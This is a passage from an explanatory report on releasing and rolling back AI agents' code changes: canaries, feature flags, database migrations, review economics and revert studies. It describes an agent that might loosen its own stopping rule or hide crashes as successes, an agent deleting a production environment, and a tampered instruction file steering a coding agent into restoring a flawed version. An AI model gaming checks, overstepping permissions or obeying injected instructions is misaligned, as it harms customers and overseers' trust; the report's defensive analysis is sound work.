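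The paper also examines 29 runs in which an attack succeeded and the responsible action could be identified. The reversibility rule would have triggered a prompt before all 29 of these actions, compared with 18 for the simpler rule. A third rule, which triggers prompts only for actions with severe effects, would have cut the prompts to 1,087 but caught only nine of the attacks. The reversibility rule catches more attacks than the simpler rule only if an agent is assumed to be able to leak data just by opening a web page. Without that assumption, both rules catch 18.

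All the runs used an old model, Claude 3.7 Sonnet. Nobody was there to answer the prompts, so the study can't show whether people would have made good decisions. It also provides little evidence about coding agents. They mostly change local files, which a harness can save easily, so a rule based on reversibility should remove more prompts for them than it did for customer service agents.

Refusing irreversible actions outright has a drawback too, because it can stop an agent from finishing its task. In *POLAR*, Kang, Cho and colleagues (2026) built a filter that blocks any change without a good enough way to reverse it. They tested it with six models on airline, retail and telecoms tasks. Average scores rose in only eight of the 18 combinations of model and task type, and the stronger models often did worse with the filter than without it. Qwen3.5-27B fell from 0.38 to 0.17 on the retail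 tasks. The scores measure completed tasks, not prevented harm, and some of the tasks would have continued if a person had been able to approve the blocked actions.

The larger danger is that the harness labels an irreversible action as reversible. The command then runs without review, and the developer learns of the mistake only when the recovery fails. The opposite error only causes an unnecessary prompt.

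Labels are easy to get wrong because the same action can be reversible in one place and not in another. `terraform destroy` would have removed Grigorev's duplicates if it had used one state file, but it used the other and removed production. Waghmare and Sufi found a smaller example in web browsers. When they reopened a closed tab, Chromium and Firefox restored unsaved text in a simple form, but Safari did not. None of the three restored the text in a more elaborate text editor.

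The harness should therefore judge each action in its actual setting. Waghmare and Sufi's rules partly do this. They put unknown tools in R4 and let a saved copy justify an R1 label only if the harness confirms, before the action runs, that the copy exists. Teams should also test recovery, because a copy may be incomplete or impossible to restore.

A person can still make a bad decision when the label in the prompt is correct. Grigorev saw the agent announce `terraform destroy` and let it go ahead because the reasoning seemed sound. A prompt with only the command would probably not have changed his mind, but one that listed the production database among the items to delete might have.

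Some reversible actions also need approval. An agent that switches off a hospital's booking system can switch it back on an hour later, but patients cannot book appointments in the meantime.

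## Releasing changes so that they can be withdrawn

A team can limit the harm from a faulty release by giving the new version to a few users first and keeping the old one available. Tests catch many faults before release, but *Canarying Releases*, a chapter of Google's site reliability workbook, warns that test environments never match production exactly, so some defects will get through. Starting with a few users matters because withdrawing a release doesn't reverse the charges it made or the emails it sent.

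Suppose an agent has rewritten the code that calculates delivery charges for an online shop, and a developer has reviewed and merged the change. The shop handles 10,000 requests a minute, of which 0.5% normally fail. The new code crashes on some foreign addresses that the tests didn't include. If it were released to every customer, 5.5% of requests would fail.

### Building one fixed version

A release service, separate from the agent, turns the merged code into a package such as a container image and labels it with a checksum, a short code calculated from the contents. It deploys that same package at every stage. If the service rebuilt the code after the trial, it might pick up a newer version of a dependency, and most customers would get software that nobody had tried.

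Small releases are easier to withdraw. If one of the 40 changes in a release is faulty, withdrawing the release also removes the 39 good ones, and someone then has to find the faulty one. Partly for this reason, Intercom, which makes customer-service software, releases its main application about 180 times per workday. Intercom's *The safety of speed* (2026) reports an average of 12 minutes from merging code to customers using it, including four minutes for the build.

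Intercom first deploys each package to a pre-production environment that serves no customers but connects to the production databases. This exposes faults that might not appear with a test database.

### Canary releases

A canary release gives the new version to a small share of users and compares its behaviour with the old version's. In the shop, a router sends 2% of customers to servers running the new delivery code. These servers are the canary, and the servers still running the old code are the control.

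The router should assign each customer, rather than each request, to either the old or the new code. Otherwise, a customer might get a delivery price from the new code and then pay through the old code, which could fail on data from the new code. Google warns that such mixing can change the control's behaviour and distort the comparison.

Monitoring also has to track the two versions separately. If 2% of requests go to a version that fails 5.5% of the time and the rest go to one that fails 0.5% of the time, the shop's overall failure rate rises only to 0.6%, which an engineer could easily mistake for normal fluctuation.

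Failed requests and slow responses are good measures for a website because customers notice both. Processor use is less reliable, since it can rise without affecting anyone. Google suggests using at most a dozen measures. Too many false alarms can lead operators to ignore the canary or turn it off.

A page can also load successfully but show the wrong price. If the agent's code charged nothing for delivery, the failure rate wouldn't change. The shop would have to compare something more directly related to what the code does, such as the average delivery charge. Intercom monitors the rate at which its customers send messages, because it considers the service down if they can't do their work, even if every server looks healthy.

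The canary and the control usually share a database, so a slow query in the new code can slow both versions and leave no difference to detect. The team therefore also needs fixed limits, such as a maximum response time for the whole shop.

If the canary passes, the release service rolls the change out more widely in steps. Amazon can take four or five business days to deploy a typical service everywhere, according to a summary by Graphite, a company that makes code-review tools. Davidovich and Chamley's *Canary analysis* reports that the navigation company Waze estimated canaries could prevent a quarter of its incidents.

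### How long a canary needs to run

The shop's 2% canary gets 200 requests a minute, or 2,000 in ten minutes. The old code would produce about 10 errors in that time, and chance alone would rarely push the number above 20. The faulty code produces about 110. A program can detect the difference well before the ten minutes are up. Over the full ten minutes, the canary causes about 100 extra failures, compared with 5,000 if every customer had the new version.

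A small rise is much harder to detect. Suppose the new code increases failures from 0.5% to 0.6%. The standard formula for the number of requests needed in each group is:

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] ÷ (p₂ − p₁)²

Here p₁ is 0.005 and p₂ is 0.006. The 1.96 sets a 5% chance of a false alarm, in either direction, when the versions are equally good. The 0.84 gives an 80% chance of detecting a real rise of this size. The result is about 86,000 requests in each group, which a 2% canary takes roughly seven hours to receive.

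The control has 49 times as much traffic as the canary, and using all of it instead of an equal-sized sample cuts the wait from seven hours to around four. Widening the canary to 20% of customers instead cuts the seven hours to 43 minutes. Widening doesn't change the number of extra failures before detection, about 86, because the test needs the same number of requests through the faulty code. It therefore makes sense to start small, rule out severe faults in a few minutes, and then widen the canary to look for subtle ones. However, a wider canary exposes more customers to faults that the measures can't detect, such as a leak of their data.

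Many services have too little traffic for a canary release to reveal small increases in errors. An application with 100 requests a minute would need a month to put 86,000 requests through a 2% canary. Its developers can still use the canary to detect crashes.

Google notes that performance faults typically appear only under heavy load, so a canary that runs overnight may miss them. Frequent releases also leave less time for each canary. Intercom deploys about 20 times an hour, or once every three minutes, so it relies more on noticing faults quickly and withdrawing the releases that caused them.

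The false-alarm rate holds only for a single comparison at a planned time. A program that repeats the test every minute and stops at the first significant result will reject far more than 5% of good releases. Testing more measures also increases false alarms. With 12 independent measures, each with a 2.5% chance of wrongly showing that things got worse, about 26% of good releases would fail at least one.

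The shop could instead use two rules. Under the first, it withdraws the canary if more than 10 of the canary's first 500 requests fail, when two or three would be normal. Under the second, it makes a single comparison after the planned number of requests.

### Parallel environments and feature flags

A team can also keep two complete production environments, one serving customers and the other idle. The team deploys the new version to the idle environment, checks it, and switches the router to it. Engineers call this blue/green deployment, although Google and AWS use the colours the opposite way round.

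The old environment keeps running after the router switches customers to the new one, so the team can send them back immediately by reversing the switch, without starting new copies of the application. AWS's *Build safe and resilient deployment pipelines for Amazon ECS* describes keeping the old environment running for a set period. After it is shut down, the team has to deploy the old version again.

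This arrangement needs twice the servers. If the router moves everyone at once, it exposes everyone to the fault, which in the shop means 500 extra failures a minute instead of 10. The team can then compare the new version only with the old one's earlier behaviour, so if the switch happens on a Monday morning, a change in errors might come from the new code or from the end of the weekend. The team can avoid these last two problems by moving customers gradually, which turns the second environment into a canary.

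A feature flag is a setting that switches new code on or off without another deployment. The agent could keep the old delivery calculation and add the new one beside it, with a flag that determines which runs. The team deploys the package with the flag off, then turns the flag on for 2% of customers. Intercom can turn a flag off for everyone in under 60 seconds.

Flags are more selective than the other methods. *Google SRE工作手册* (Beyer, Murphy and colleagues, 2020), the Chinese edition of Google's workbook, points out that a team can disable only the faulty features in a release until the next build. But a flag controls only the code placed behind it. If the agent also upgraded a shared library for the new calculation, turning off the flag leaves the upgrade in place. Adding a flag during an outage also requires the deployment that flags are meant to avoid.

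Flags also add complexity, because each one leaves two versions of some behaviour to test until somebody removes the flag. Intercom created more than 560 flags in three months.

Flags take effect so quickly that a wrong setting can reach every server within a minute. Configuration files carry the same risk. *The Rollback Is the Product* (paddo, 2026) recounts how an oversized configuration file crashed Cloudflare's network for nearly six hours in November 2025. Amazon sends flag and configuration changes through release pipelines with automatic rollback, according to Graphite. A team that lets an agent change flags should do the same.

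### Redeploying an old version or reverting a commit

Suppose the shop releases the agent's delivery code as version 42, and a colleague's fix to the search page follows in version 43. An hour later, someone notices that delivery prices are wrong.

Redeploying version 41 is usually the fastest remedy if there is no flag. The package already exists, so nobody has to build or test anything. But customers also lose the search fix.

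Reverting the agent's commit keeps the search fix. Git creates a new commit that undoes the agent's edits, and the release service then has to build, test and deploy the result as version 44. If the colleague had edited the same lines as the agent, Git would report a conflict, and someone would have to resolve it during the outage.

The team will often need to redeploy version 41 first and then remove the faulty commit from the main branch. Redeploying protects customers, but the next release would bring the fault back if the commit were still there. When an engineer at Intercom starts a manual rollback, the system locks the production pipeline until someone has removed the bad code.

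| Method | What it withdraws | How quickly |
|---|---|---|
| Stop a canary | The whole release, for the canary's users | As soon as the router changes |
| Switch back to the old environment | The whole release, for everyone | As soon as the router changes, if the old environment is still running |
| Turn off a feature flag | One feature | Under 60 seconds at Intercom |
| Redeploy an earlier version | That release and everything released since | Usually minutes, with no new build |
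| Revert a commit | One change | A full build and release, about 12 minutes at Intercom |

Intercom's automatic rollback returns to the release that was running 20 minutes earlier. At 20 deployments an hour, that withdraws about seven releases, most of them probably harmless. The system doesn't have to identify the faulty one first. AWS similarly advises protecting customers before finding out whether the new deployment caused the problem.

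### Why a database change can block a rollback

Suppose the agent's next task is to rename the `postcode` column in the address table to `postal_code`. It writes the migration and updates the code to match. The tests pass because they run only the new code with the new column.

In production, this change would break the shop during the canary. The two versions share a database, and 98% of customers would still be using the old code, which queries a column that no longer exists. Withdrawing the canary would move the other 2% to the broken version too. A feature flag wouldn't help, because the old code path needs the missing column.

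The same problem can arise without a migration. AWS's *Ensuring rollback safety during deployments* identifies changes in how programs store or exchange data as the most common reason a rollback becomes impossible. If a new version starts compressing the files it saves, the old version can't read them.

Amazon splits a change to a data format into two deployments. After the first, every server can read the new format but still writes the old one. After the second, servers write the new format. A team can undo the second deployment safely, because the version it returns to can read both formats. It can't then undo the first as well, because some data is already in the new format, which the original version can't read. Amazon usually waits a few days between the two deployments in case it needs to return to the original version.

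Renaming a column safely takes more stages.

| Stage | Code reads | Code writes | Going back |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Add an empty `postal_code` column | Old column | Old column | Safe, because the code ignores the new column |
| 2. Write to both columns | Old column | Both | Safe, but the new column will miss later changes |
| 3. Copy the old data across | Old column | Both | Safe, but the team must copy again before trying stage 4 |
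| 4. Move readers to the new column | New column | Both | Safe, because the old column is still up to date |
| 5. Stop writing to the old column | New column | New column | Safe to stage 4 only |
| 6. Delete the old column | New column | New column | Only code from stage 5 works |

The copying in stage 3 has to wait until every server writes to both columns. If one server still runs the original code, it might change an address after that row has been copied, and the new column would keep the old address. Deployment tools can report success when only a minimum number of servers have updated, so AWS recommends checking every server. A program should also compare the two columns row by row before stage 4.

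The new column must accept empty values in stage 1, or the original code won't be able to save an address. The old column must accept them by stage 5, because the code then stops filling it in.

The team should delete the old column only when nothing still needs it, including any version the team supports or might redeploy, scheduled reports, and other programs that read the table. A rename might take two weeks if the main stages are a few days apart, and the agent can only wait between them. An agent that treats the whole job as one task may combine the stages, so the team should assign each stage as a separate task.

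### Rehearsing the rollback

A team that has never tried a rollback can't be sure that it will work. Someone may have deleted the old package, or the old version may need a password that has since changed. Even if the old version starts normally, it may fail when it reads data written by the newer one.

AWS describes a method called upgrade-downgrade testing. In a test environment with simulated customer traffic, engineers deploy the new version to about half the servers and leave it long enough for every kind of request and background job to run. They update the remaining servers, then return all of them to the old version in the same gradual way. The change passes if no errors appear at any stage.

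The test has to use several servers and update them gradually. One team at Amazon had a test environment with a single server for each service, so the old and new versions never ran together, and a change that had passed every test caused errors in production. Another test environment had several servers but updated them all at once to save time, and its tests missed a fault for the same reason. A coding agent's test environment will often have just one copy of the application, so its tests could easily miss the `postcode` fault.

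Vercel, which hosts websites and applications, rehearsed in production how to switch to a backup database the summer before an outage at Microsoft's cloud service, Azure. Vercel's *Agent responsibly* credits that rehearsal with protecting its customers during the outage.

### Who controls the release and the rollback

The release service, not the agent that wrote the change, should hold the credential that deploys it. The service should accept only merged code and apply a stopping rule that the team set beforehand. An engineer on duty should be able to stop the release at any time.

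The stopping rule gives little protection if the agent can edit it. An agent whose task is to get the delivery code released might decide that the limit of 10 failures is too strict and raise it to 100. It could also leave the rule alone and make the code catch the crash and return an empty page marked as successful. The failure count would then fall to zero while customers still couldn't order. Neither requires bad intent, since agents already work around obstacles in pursuit of the user's goal. The limits should therefore be stored where the agent can't change them, and at least one measure, such as the number of payments received, should come from outside the code it is changing.

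The code also has to stay the same during the trial. For agents that update themselves, *Evidence-Governed Adoption of Self-Generated Updates in Autonomous AI Agents* (2026) proposes that the new version should not be able to modify itself during the canary and that each modified version should start again as a new candidate. Likewise, if the agent makes a small correction to the shop's code after six hours, the results from those six hours come from different code. The paper also recommends recording the exact versions, the amount of traffic, the measurements and the reason for any rollback.

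Agents' power to roll back changes also needs limits. *You're Right, Let Me Fix It* (2026) tested how agents respond when they are falsely accused of mistakes. In one scenario, a live checkout system had been upgraded to a version of Node.js that fixed a critical security flaw. A teammate blamed the upgrade for a failed build, and a tampered instruction file included a direction to restore the earlier version. OpenCode, a coding agent running the model Grok-4.5, restored it and reopened the flaw. Claude Code, running the same model, noticed the conflict with the security record and changed nothing. One pair of runs can't establish which coding agent is safer, but this pair shows that an attacker can use a rollback to bring back a security flaw.

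A release service can reduce this risk by keeping a list of versions that are safe to return to and removing any with a known security flaw. An agent could reasonably be allowed to stop a canary, since that leaves most customers on the version they already had. Choosing an older version for everyone should require a person or a rule that the agent can't change.

*AI-Augmented CI/CD Pipelines* (2025) describes an agent that watched a web application's canary and rolled it back when errors or delays passed preset limits. This cut downtime by an estimated 30% compared with waiting for a person. An ordinary program could also check those limits, so the estimate supports automatic rollback more than it supports using a language model to do it. The agent could also adjust feature flags, which gave it some control over how far a change spread.

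### What has happened when agents release changes

In June 2026, Vercel's chief executive, Guillermo Rauch, said that agents triggered more than half of the platform's six million daily deployments, up from under 3% six months earlier, according to paddo. The six million include temporary previews that customers never see.

Vercel also lets an agent approve some changes to the company's own software. *58% of PRs in our largest monorepo merge without human review* (Phamous, Taylor and Dodds, 2026) describes a repository with more than 400 pull requests a week, where an agent reviews and merges 58% of them without human review. The average time to merge fell from 29 hours to 10.9.

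Vercel introduced this in phases and set stopping rules for the whole experiment. At first, the model only labelled each pull request as low or high risk, and engineers spent about three weeks improving its accuracy. The company would have ended the experiment if the share of reverted changes passed 5.1%, three times the normal 1.7%, if rollbacks exceeded 7.2 a week, or if the team turned against it. These limits were loose. At 400 pull requests a week, the 5.1% limit allowed about 20 reverts, compared with the normal seven.

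Honeycomb, which makes software-monitoring tools, deploys every hour instead of using canaries. It releases about 70 pull requests a day and reverts one to three. Honeycomb acknowledges that every customer gets a bad change at once but says it can usually recover within the hour. By June 2026, AI had written at least 82.6% of its new code. Honeycomb's *30 to 70 PRs a Day* reports that incidents rose roughly in line with the number of changes. The risk per change therefore stayed about the same, but customers experienced more incidents.

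In general, agents' changes don't seem to need reverting more often than people's. *Not All Agents Are Equal* (Kraishan, 2026) followed merged pull requests in public repositories for 90 days and found revert rates of 6.1% for Codex, 11.5% for people and 14.5% for Devin. Three other agents, Copilot, Cursor and Claude Code, were close to the human rate. The study identified reverts from commit messages on each change's most-edited file, so it missed rewrites that weren't labelled as reverts and may have counted reverts of other work. The agents may also have had easier tasks, and the data ends in July 2025, so it describes much older models.

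Automatic rollback has worked in at least a few reported cases. Anderson's *My System Reverted a Production Failure While I Was Asleep* describes an agent that merged and deployed a change at 03:53 in April 2026. A separate rollback agent waited a minute, found that the application wasn't responding, and reverted the commit by 03:56. There was no canary, so the failure affected the whole service. The check tested only whether the application responded, so it would have missed an error such as a wrong price.

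LaunchDarkly's *Stories from the Factory Floor* (2026) describes how one of the company's engineers released a faulty cleanup, which its automated system withdrew before most users saw it. The account promotes the kind of feature-flag software LaunchDarkly sells, but it does show a gradual release limiting a mistake that a person had missed.

Repairing a live system with new code can go less smoothly. *Where LLM Agents Get Stuck Debugging Databases* (Pinto, 2026) describes how Claude Code handled eight database incidents in a company's messaging system over ten days. The agent eventually reached the right diagnosis each time, but its first explanation was wrong in all five incidents that involved processes interfering with each other. The fixes took 22 commits, and one urgent fix introduced a new bug. Each deployment took about 12 minutes, so wrong guesses were slow to test.

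Pinto suggests testing such guesses with a fast canary. Redeploying an old version might have removed the faulty fix, but it wouldn't have solved problems that had been in the code for months and appeared only as traffic grew.

A release process can't protect production if an agent can bypass it. In December 2025, part of AWS stopped working after engineers let Amazon's coding agent, Kiro, make changes. Reuters cites a Financial Times report that Kiro decided to "delete and recreate the environment", causing a 13-hour interruption. Amazon disputes that AI was the cause and blames a misconfigured role that granted overly broad permissions. It says the event affected only a cost-reporting service in one of its 39 regions. On either account, permissions allowed a destructive change to be made directly in production. Amazon has since made peer review mandatory for production access.

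## How reversibility changes the cost of a mistake

Fast rollback lowers the cost of most faulty releases, which changes how much a team should spend on preventing them. Some faults remain expensive, and a few rare losses can outweigh everything rollback saves. The amounts in the calculations below are illustrative unless a source is named.

### Harm from a faulty release

For a fault that makes requests fail, the harm is:

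failed requests = failures per minute at full release × share of users exposed × minutes until withdrawal

In the online shop, the faulty delivery code would cause 500 extra failures a minute if every customer received it. An hour at full release would cause 500 × 1 × 60 = 30,000 extra failures. A 2% canary that the team withdraws after 12 minutes would cause 500 × 0.02 × 12 = 120, or 250 times fewer. The smaller audience accounts for a factor of 50, and the faster withdrawal for a factor of five.

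Without a canary, the team would have to withdraw the release within about 14 seconds to limit failures to 120. A fault in a 2% canary would take 50 hours to do as much harm as it would in one hour at full release.

The formula assumes that failures happen at a steady rate and that the harm stops when the team withdraws the release. The second assumption is roughly true of a page that fails to load, since the customer can try again later, but not of a double charge, which the company still has to refund.

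### When a review is worth its cost

A team can also catch faults before release by having a person review each change. The expected cost of a change is:

expected cost = r + p(1 − d)L

Here r is the cost of the review, p is the chance that the change contains a fault, d is the share of faults that the review catches, and L is the loss from a fault that gets through. Without a review, r and d are both zero, so the cost is pL.

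Suppose 3% of changes contain a fault, and a $20 review catches half of them.

| Loss per escaped fault | Cost without review | Cost with review | Losses the review prevents |
|---|---|---|---|
| $10,000 | $300 | $170 | $150 |
| $100 | $3 | $21.50 | $1.50 |

If an escaped fault costs $10,000, the $20 review prevents $150 of losses. If a canary and fast rollback cut that cost to $100, the same review prevents only $1.50. The review pays for itself when an escaped fault costs more than about $1,333.

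This is the economic case for letting an agent merge low-risk changes without human review, as Vercel does. It leaves out other benefits of review, such as spreading knowledge of the code through the team. It also depends on counting all the drawbacks of review, including the wait. Kraishan found that Claude Code's pull requests waited a median of 12.6 hours for their first human review, compared with one to four hours for other agents', probably because Claude Code's were much larger.

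### Rare losses that rollback leaves untouched

Suppose each change has a 0.1% chance of causing an irreversible loss of $1 million, for example by publishing customers' private records. That adds 0.001 × $1,000,000 = $1,000 to the expected cost of every change. Rollback doesn't reduce this cost, because withdrawing the code doesn't make the records private again.

With fast rollback, ordinary faults cost $3 per change and irreversible faults cost $1,000, more than 99% of the total. A perfect, instant rollback could save only another $3. A review that caught half of the irreversible faults would save $500, and removing the code's access to the records might save nearly all of the $1,000.

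A 0.1% chance is high, since a team that merged 400 changes a week would expect such a loss about every two and a half weeks. But the review would still be worth $20 if the chance were only one in 25,000, and a team can't easily tell from experience that its own risk is lower than that. Even if the true chance were 0.3%, about one team in 20 would get through 1,000 changes without a loss.

Expected cost also understates the danger to a small company that a $1 million loss would bankrupt. Such a company should pay more than the expected cost to avoid that loss.

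### DORA's evidence on AI and failed releases

These calculations use a fixed chance of a fault, but that chance may change when a team starts using AI. DORA, a research programme at Google Cloud, surveyed nearly 5,000 technology professionals in June and July 2025. In *State of AI-assisted Software Development* (2025), DORA combines two rates into a measure called instability. The change fail rate is the share of deployments that need immediate intervention, such as a rollback or an urgent fix. The rework rate is the share of deployments that are unplanned and made in response to an incident in production.

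Only 16.7% of respondents reported a change fail rate of 4% or less, and nearly 38% reported more than 16%. After a failed deployment, 21.3% usually recovered within an hour and 56.5% within a day. The 12-minute withdrawal in the shop example is therefore faster than most respondents' usual recovery.

In 2024, DORA estimated that a 25% increase in AI adoption was associated with 7.2% more instability and 1.5% less throughput, its measure of how quickly and how often changes reach production. In 2025, people who used AI more reported higher throughput, but still more instability.

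The 2025 effects were modest. DORA plots them on a scale that ends at 0.2 standard deviations, and the effect on instability was the second largest of ten. Nathen Harvey, who leads DORA, told TechTarget that the improvements linked to AI were real but not huge.

The survey can't establish that AI caused the failures. DORA compared people with similar traits, workplaces and processes, but a team under pressure to deliver might both use more AI and release more faults. DORA's measure of AI adoption also includes how much people trust AI's output, so some of the instability might come from people who check it less carefully. 61% of respondents had never used AI in an autonomous agent mode, so the results are weak evidence about today's coding agents.

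DORA also tested the argument that fast fixes make instability acceptable. If AI helped teams repair faults before they mattered, instability should do less harm where people use AI more. DORA found no sign of this, and instability was still associated with worse products and more burnout. However, the test compared levels of AI use rather than speeds of recovery, so it doesn't show whether fast rollback reduces the harm.

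In *The ROI of AI-assisted Software Development* (2026), DORA calculates the cost of instability in a worked example. A company makes 50 deployments a year and 5% of them fail. Each failure takes four hours to repair, and an hour of downtime costs $100,000, so failures cost $1 million a year. After adopting AI, the company makes 56 deployments a year and 6% fail, which raises the annual cost by $344,000. Of the increase, $120,000 comes from the extra deployments and $224,000 from the higher failure rate.

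The inputs are assumptions, but the example shows how much recovery time matters. If the company cut its repair time from four hours to just under three, it would cancel the whole increase. The example also assumes that every failure is an outage for all users. If a 2% canary caught half the failures, the yearly cost would fall to about $685,000, even if repairs still took four hours.

DORA expects the rise in instability to be temporary, while teams adapt to AI, and some newer evidence supports this. *Your AI software factory has an inventory problem* (Confident Commit, 2026) reports on 22 million automated workflows that ran in August on CircleCI, a service for building and testing code. Success rates on main branches had recovered from a five-year low, and developers were fixing broken branches sooner. These figures cover builds and tests, not failures in production.

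### How often teams revert agents' changes

Studies of public code give a more direct comparison between agents and people, but they count different things.

Kraishan's study of revert rates, described in the previous section, covered 37,623 pull requests. Greptile's *rise of the overnight agents* compares agent-written and human-written pull requests by the same developers in April 2026. *Will It Survive?* (2026) followed individual lines of code after teams merged them. Vaughan's *Agent-Generated Code Churns Faster* (2026) summarises a study of 110,000 pull requests that also tracked how long lines lasted.

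| Source | What it counted | Agents compared with people |
|---|---|---|
| Kraishan | Reverts within 90 days | Codex had half the odds of a revert and Devin 1.3 times the odds; three others showed no clear difference |
| Greptile | Reverts per 1,000 pull requests | 3.4 against 3.0 for one-file changes; 2.6 against 3.6 for changes to more than ten files |
| *Will It Survive?* | Time until someone changed a line, for 648,959 lines in 215 repositories | Agents' lines did not change sooner |
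| Study summarised by Vaughan | Share of added lines still present, measured every three days | People's lines lasted at about twice the rate |

Greptile's more recent figures also suggest that agents in general aren't much worse than people. The two studies of how long lines of code last disagree, possibly because *Will It Survive?* compared agents and people within the same repositories. Young projects rewrite their code more often than mature ones, so a comparison across different projects can make whoever works on the young ones look worse.

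The same problem affects Kraishan's results. The human pull requests came from 810 repositories, but about 70% of the agents' pull requests came from other repositories. The Claude Code result is based on only 267 merged pull requests and is consistent with anything from 40% lower odds of a revert to 36% higher. Greptile's comparison controls for differences between developers, but a developer may still give the agent easier work. Greptile also sells an AI code reviewer.

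A revert rate is a poor substitute for p in the cost formula. People's changes were reverted 11.5% of the time in Kraishan's study but only about 0.3% of the time in Greptile's. A $20 review that catches half of all faults pays for itself when an escaped fault costs more than about $350 at the first rate, or more than $13,000 at the second. A team should therefore count its own faults instead of using a published rate.

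Counting reverts also misses faults that someone repairs with a new change. *Who Finishes the Job?* (2026) cites work by Rahman and Shihab, who found that people modified agents' code less often than human code, but that a larger share of those modifications were corrections. The count can also include changes that weren't faulty, because teams sometimes remove working code during a redesign, as *When AI Teammates Meet Code Review* (2026) points out.

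Agents are making many more changes, and even at the same failure rate as people's, twice as many changes produce twice as many faults to withdraw. Greptile's *Agent leaderboard* (2026) estimates that agents wrote 0.86% of new pull requests in February 2025 and 27.6% in April 2026. InfoQ's *Spotify More Than Doubled Monthly Code Changes as AI Accelerated Development* (2026) reports that Spotify changed its testing, monitoring and rollback capacity to cope with the volume.

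The studies cited here cover how often changes fail. None measures the loss from each fault or compares similar teams with fast and slow rollback, so the claim that rollback reduces that loss still depends mainly on the arithmetic.

### Faults that nobody notices

A team can't withdraw a release until it knows something is wrong. Suppose the new delivery code saves one wrong address a minute without producing an error. After three weeks, the database contains about 30,000 wrong addresses, which equals the number of requests that fail during an hour of the obvious crash. Rolling back the code prevents more wrong addresses from being saved, but it doesn't correct the ones already in the database.

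A canary that measures only failed requests won't catch a bug that saves wrong addresses. To limit the damage, the team also needs to check the data, for example with a nightly program that compares saved addresses with the original orders. If the team keeps those orders, it can rebuild the correct addresses, but neither step recovers a parcel that has already gone to the wrong house.

Security flaws are harder to notice because they may cause no failures until an attacker uses them. Kraishan searched the added code for patterns associated with security flaws, such as a password written into a program. At least one appeared in 2.9% of the agents' pull requests and 4.6% of people's. Claude Code's rate was 9.5%, but its changes were about eight times the usual size. These patterns aren't confirmed flaws, and the search would miss many real flaws. Agents may be no worse than people on this measure.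 But rollback is a weak defence against stolen data, so checks for security flaws have to happen before release.

### The same error in many places

The cost formula gives an average, which can hide whether failures happen together. Suppose agents make the same library upgrade in 100 services, each with a 3% chance of failure. If the failures are independent, about three services will fail. If the upgrades all depend on the same assumption, there is a 3% chance that it is wrong and all 100 fail.

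The average is three failures in both cases, but rollback works much better when three services fail at a time than when 100 do. If five engineers each need 12 minutes to restore a service, they can restore three services in 12 minutes, but 100 would take them four hours. The loss per failure rises because most services have to wait for an engineer.

Using several models may not help much, because they might well all make the same mistake. In the ROGUE-AI experiments, the rebuilt situation explained far more of the variation in harm than the choice of model did. It is safer to upgrade one service, wait for the result, and then continue in small groups. The team should also label the changes as one batch so that a single command can withdraw them all.

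### Later changes that build on the fault

Reverting a change gets harder as other code comes to rely on it. Suppose a team merges a faulty change, then merges 20 more changes an hour, each with a 1% chance of depending on the faulty one. After an hour, there is an 82% chance that nothing depends on it and the team can remove it cleanly. After eight hours, that chance is 20%.

Redeploying an old version would lose a day of other people's work, and a database change may have made it impossible. It is often better to leave the code in place and write a correction, which takes longer and may introduce a new fault.

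Agents make a faulty change harder to revert because they add later changes faster, and a second agent will usually treat the faulty code as correct. A feature flag helps if the later changes work with the flag off. Otherwise, the most useful protection is to find faults within the first hour or so, while a clean revert is still likely.

### Whether easy rollback encourages carelessness

Developers who know they can undo a release in minutes may test it less and skim the review. Some of this is sensible. If an escaped fault costs $100 and a $20 review prevents $1.50 of damage on average, the team saves money by skipping the review.

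Reversible faults would have to become much more common to cancel the benefit of fast rollback. In the earlier example, rollback cut the loss per fault from $10,000 to $100, so at a 3% fault rate the average cost per change fell from $300 to $3. Even if carelessness tripled the fault rate to 9%, the average cost would rise only to $9 if those faults were reversible.

The same carelessness could spread to changes that can't be undone. With the 0.1% chance of a $1 million loss, each change costs an average of $1,300 without fast rollback and $1,003 with it. If developers became slightly less careful and the chance rose to 0.13%, the average cost with rollback would be $1,303, which would cancel all the savings from rollback.

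There is little direct evidence on whether easy reverts make teams more careless. At Honeycomb, which relies on fast reverts, the risk per change stayed about the same. In DORA's survey, about 40% of respondents were in the two groups of teams that combined above-average speed with low instability. This suggests that teams can release often without being careless, although the teams in those groups may simply be better at both speed and stability.

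A team can watch for carelessness by tracking how many changes it rolls back as well as how quickly it does so, because recovery time can stay short while the number of faults rises. The team should also decide which changes need a full review based on the worst loss each could cause. A change to who can see customers' records would need one, while a new button could ship without anyone reading the code.
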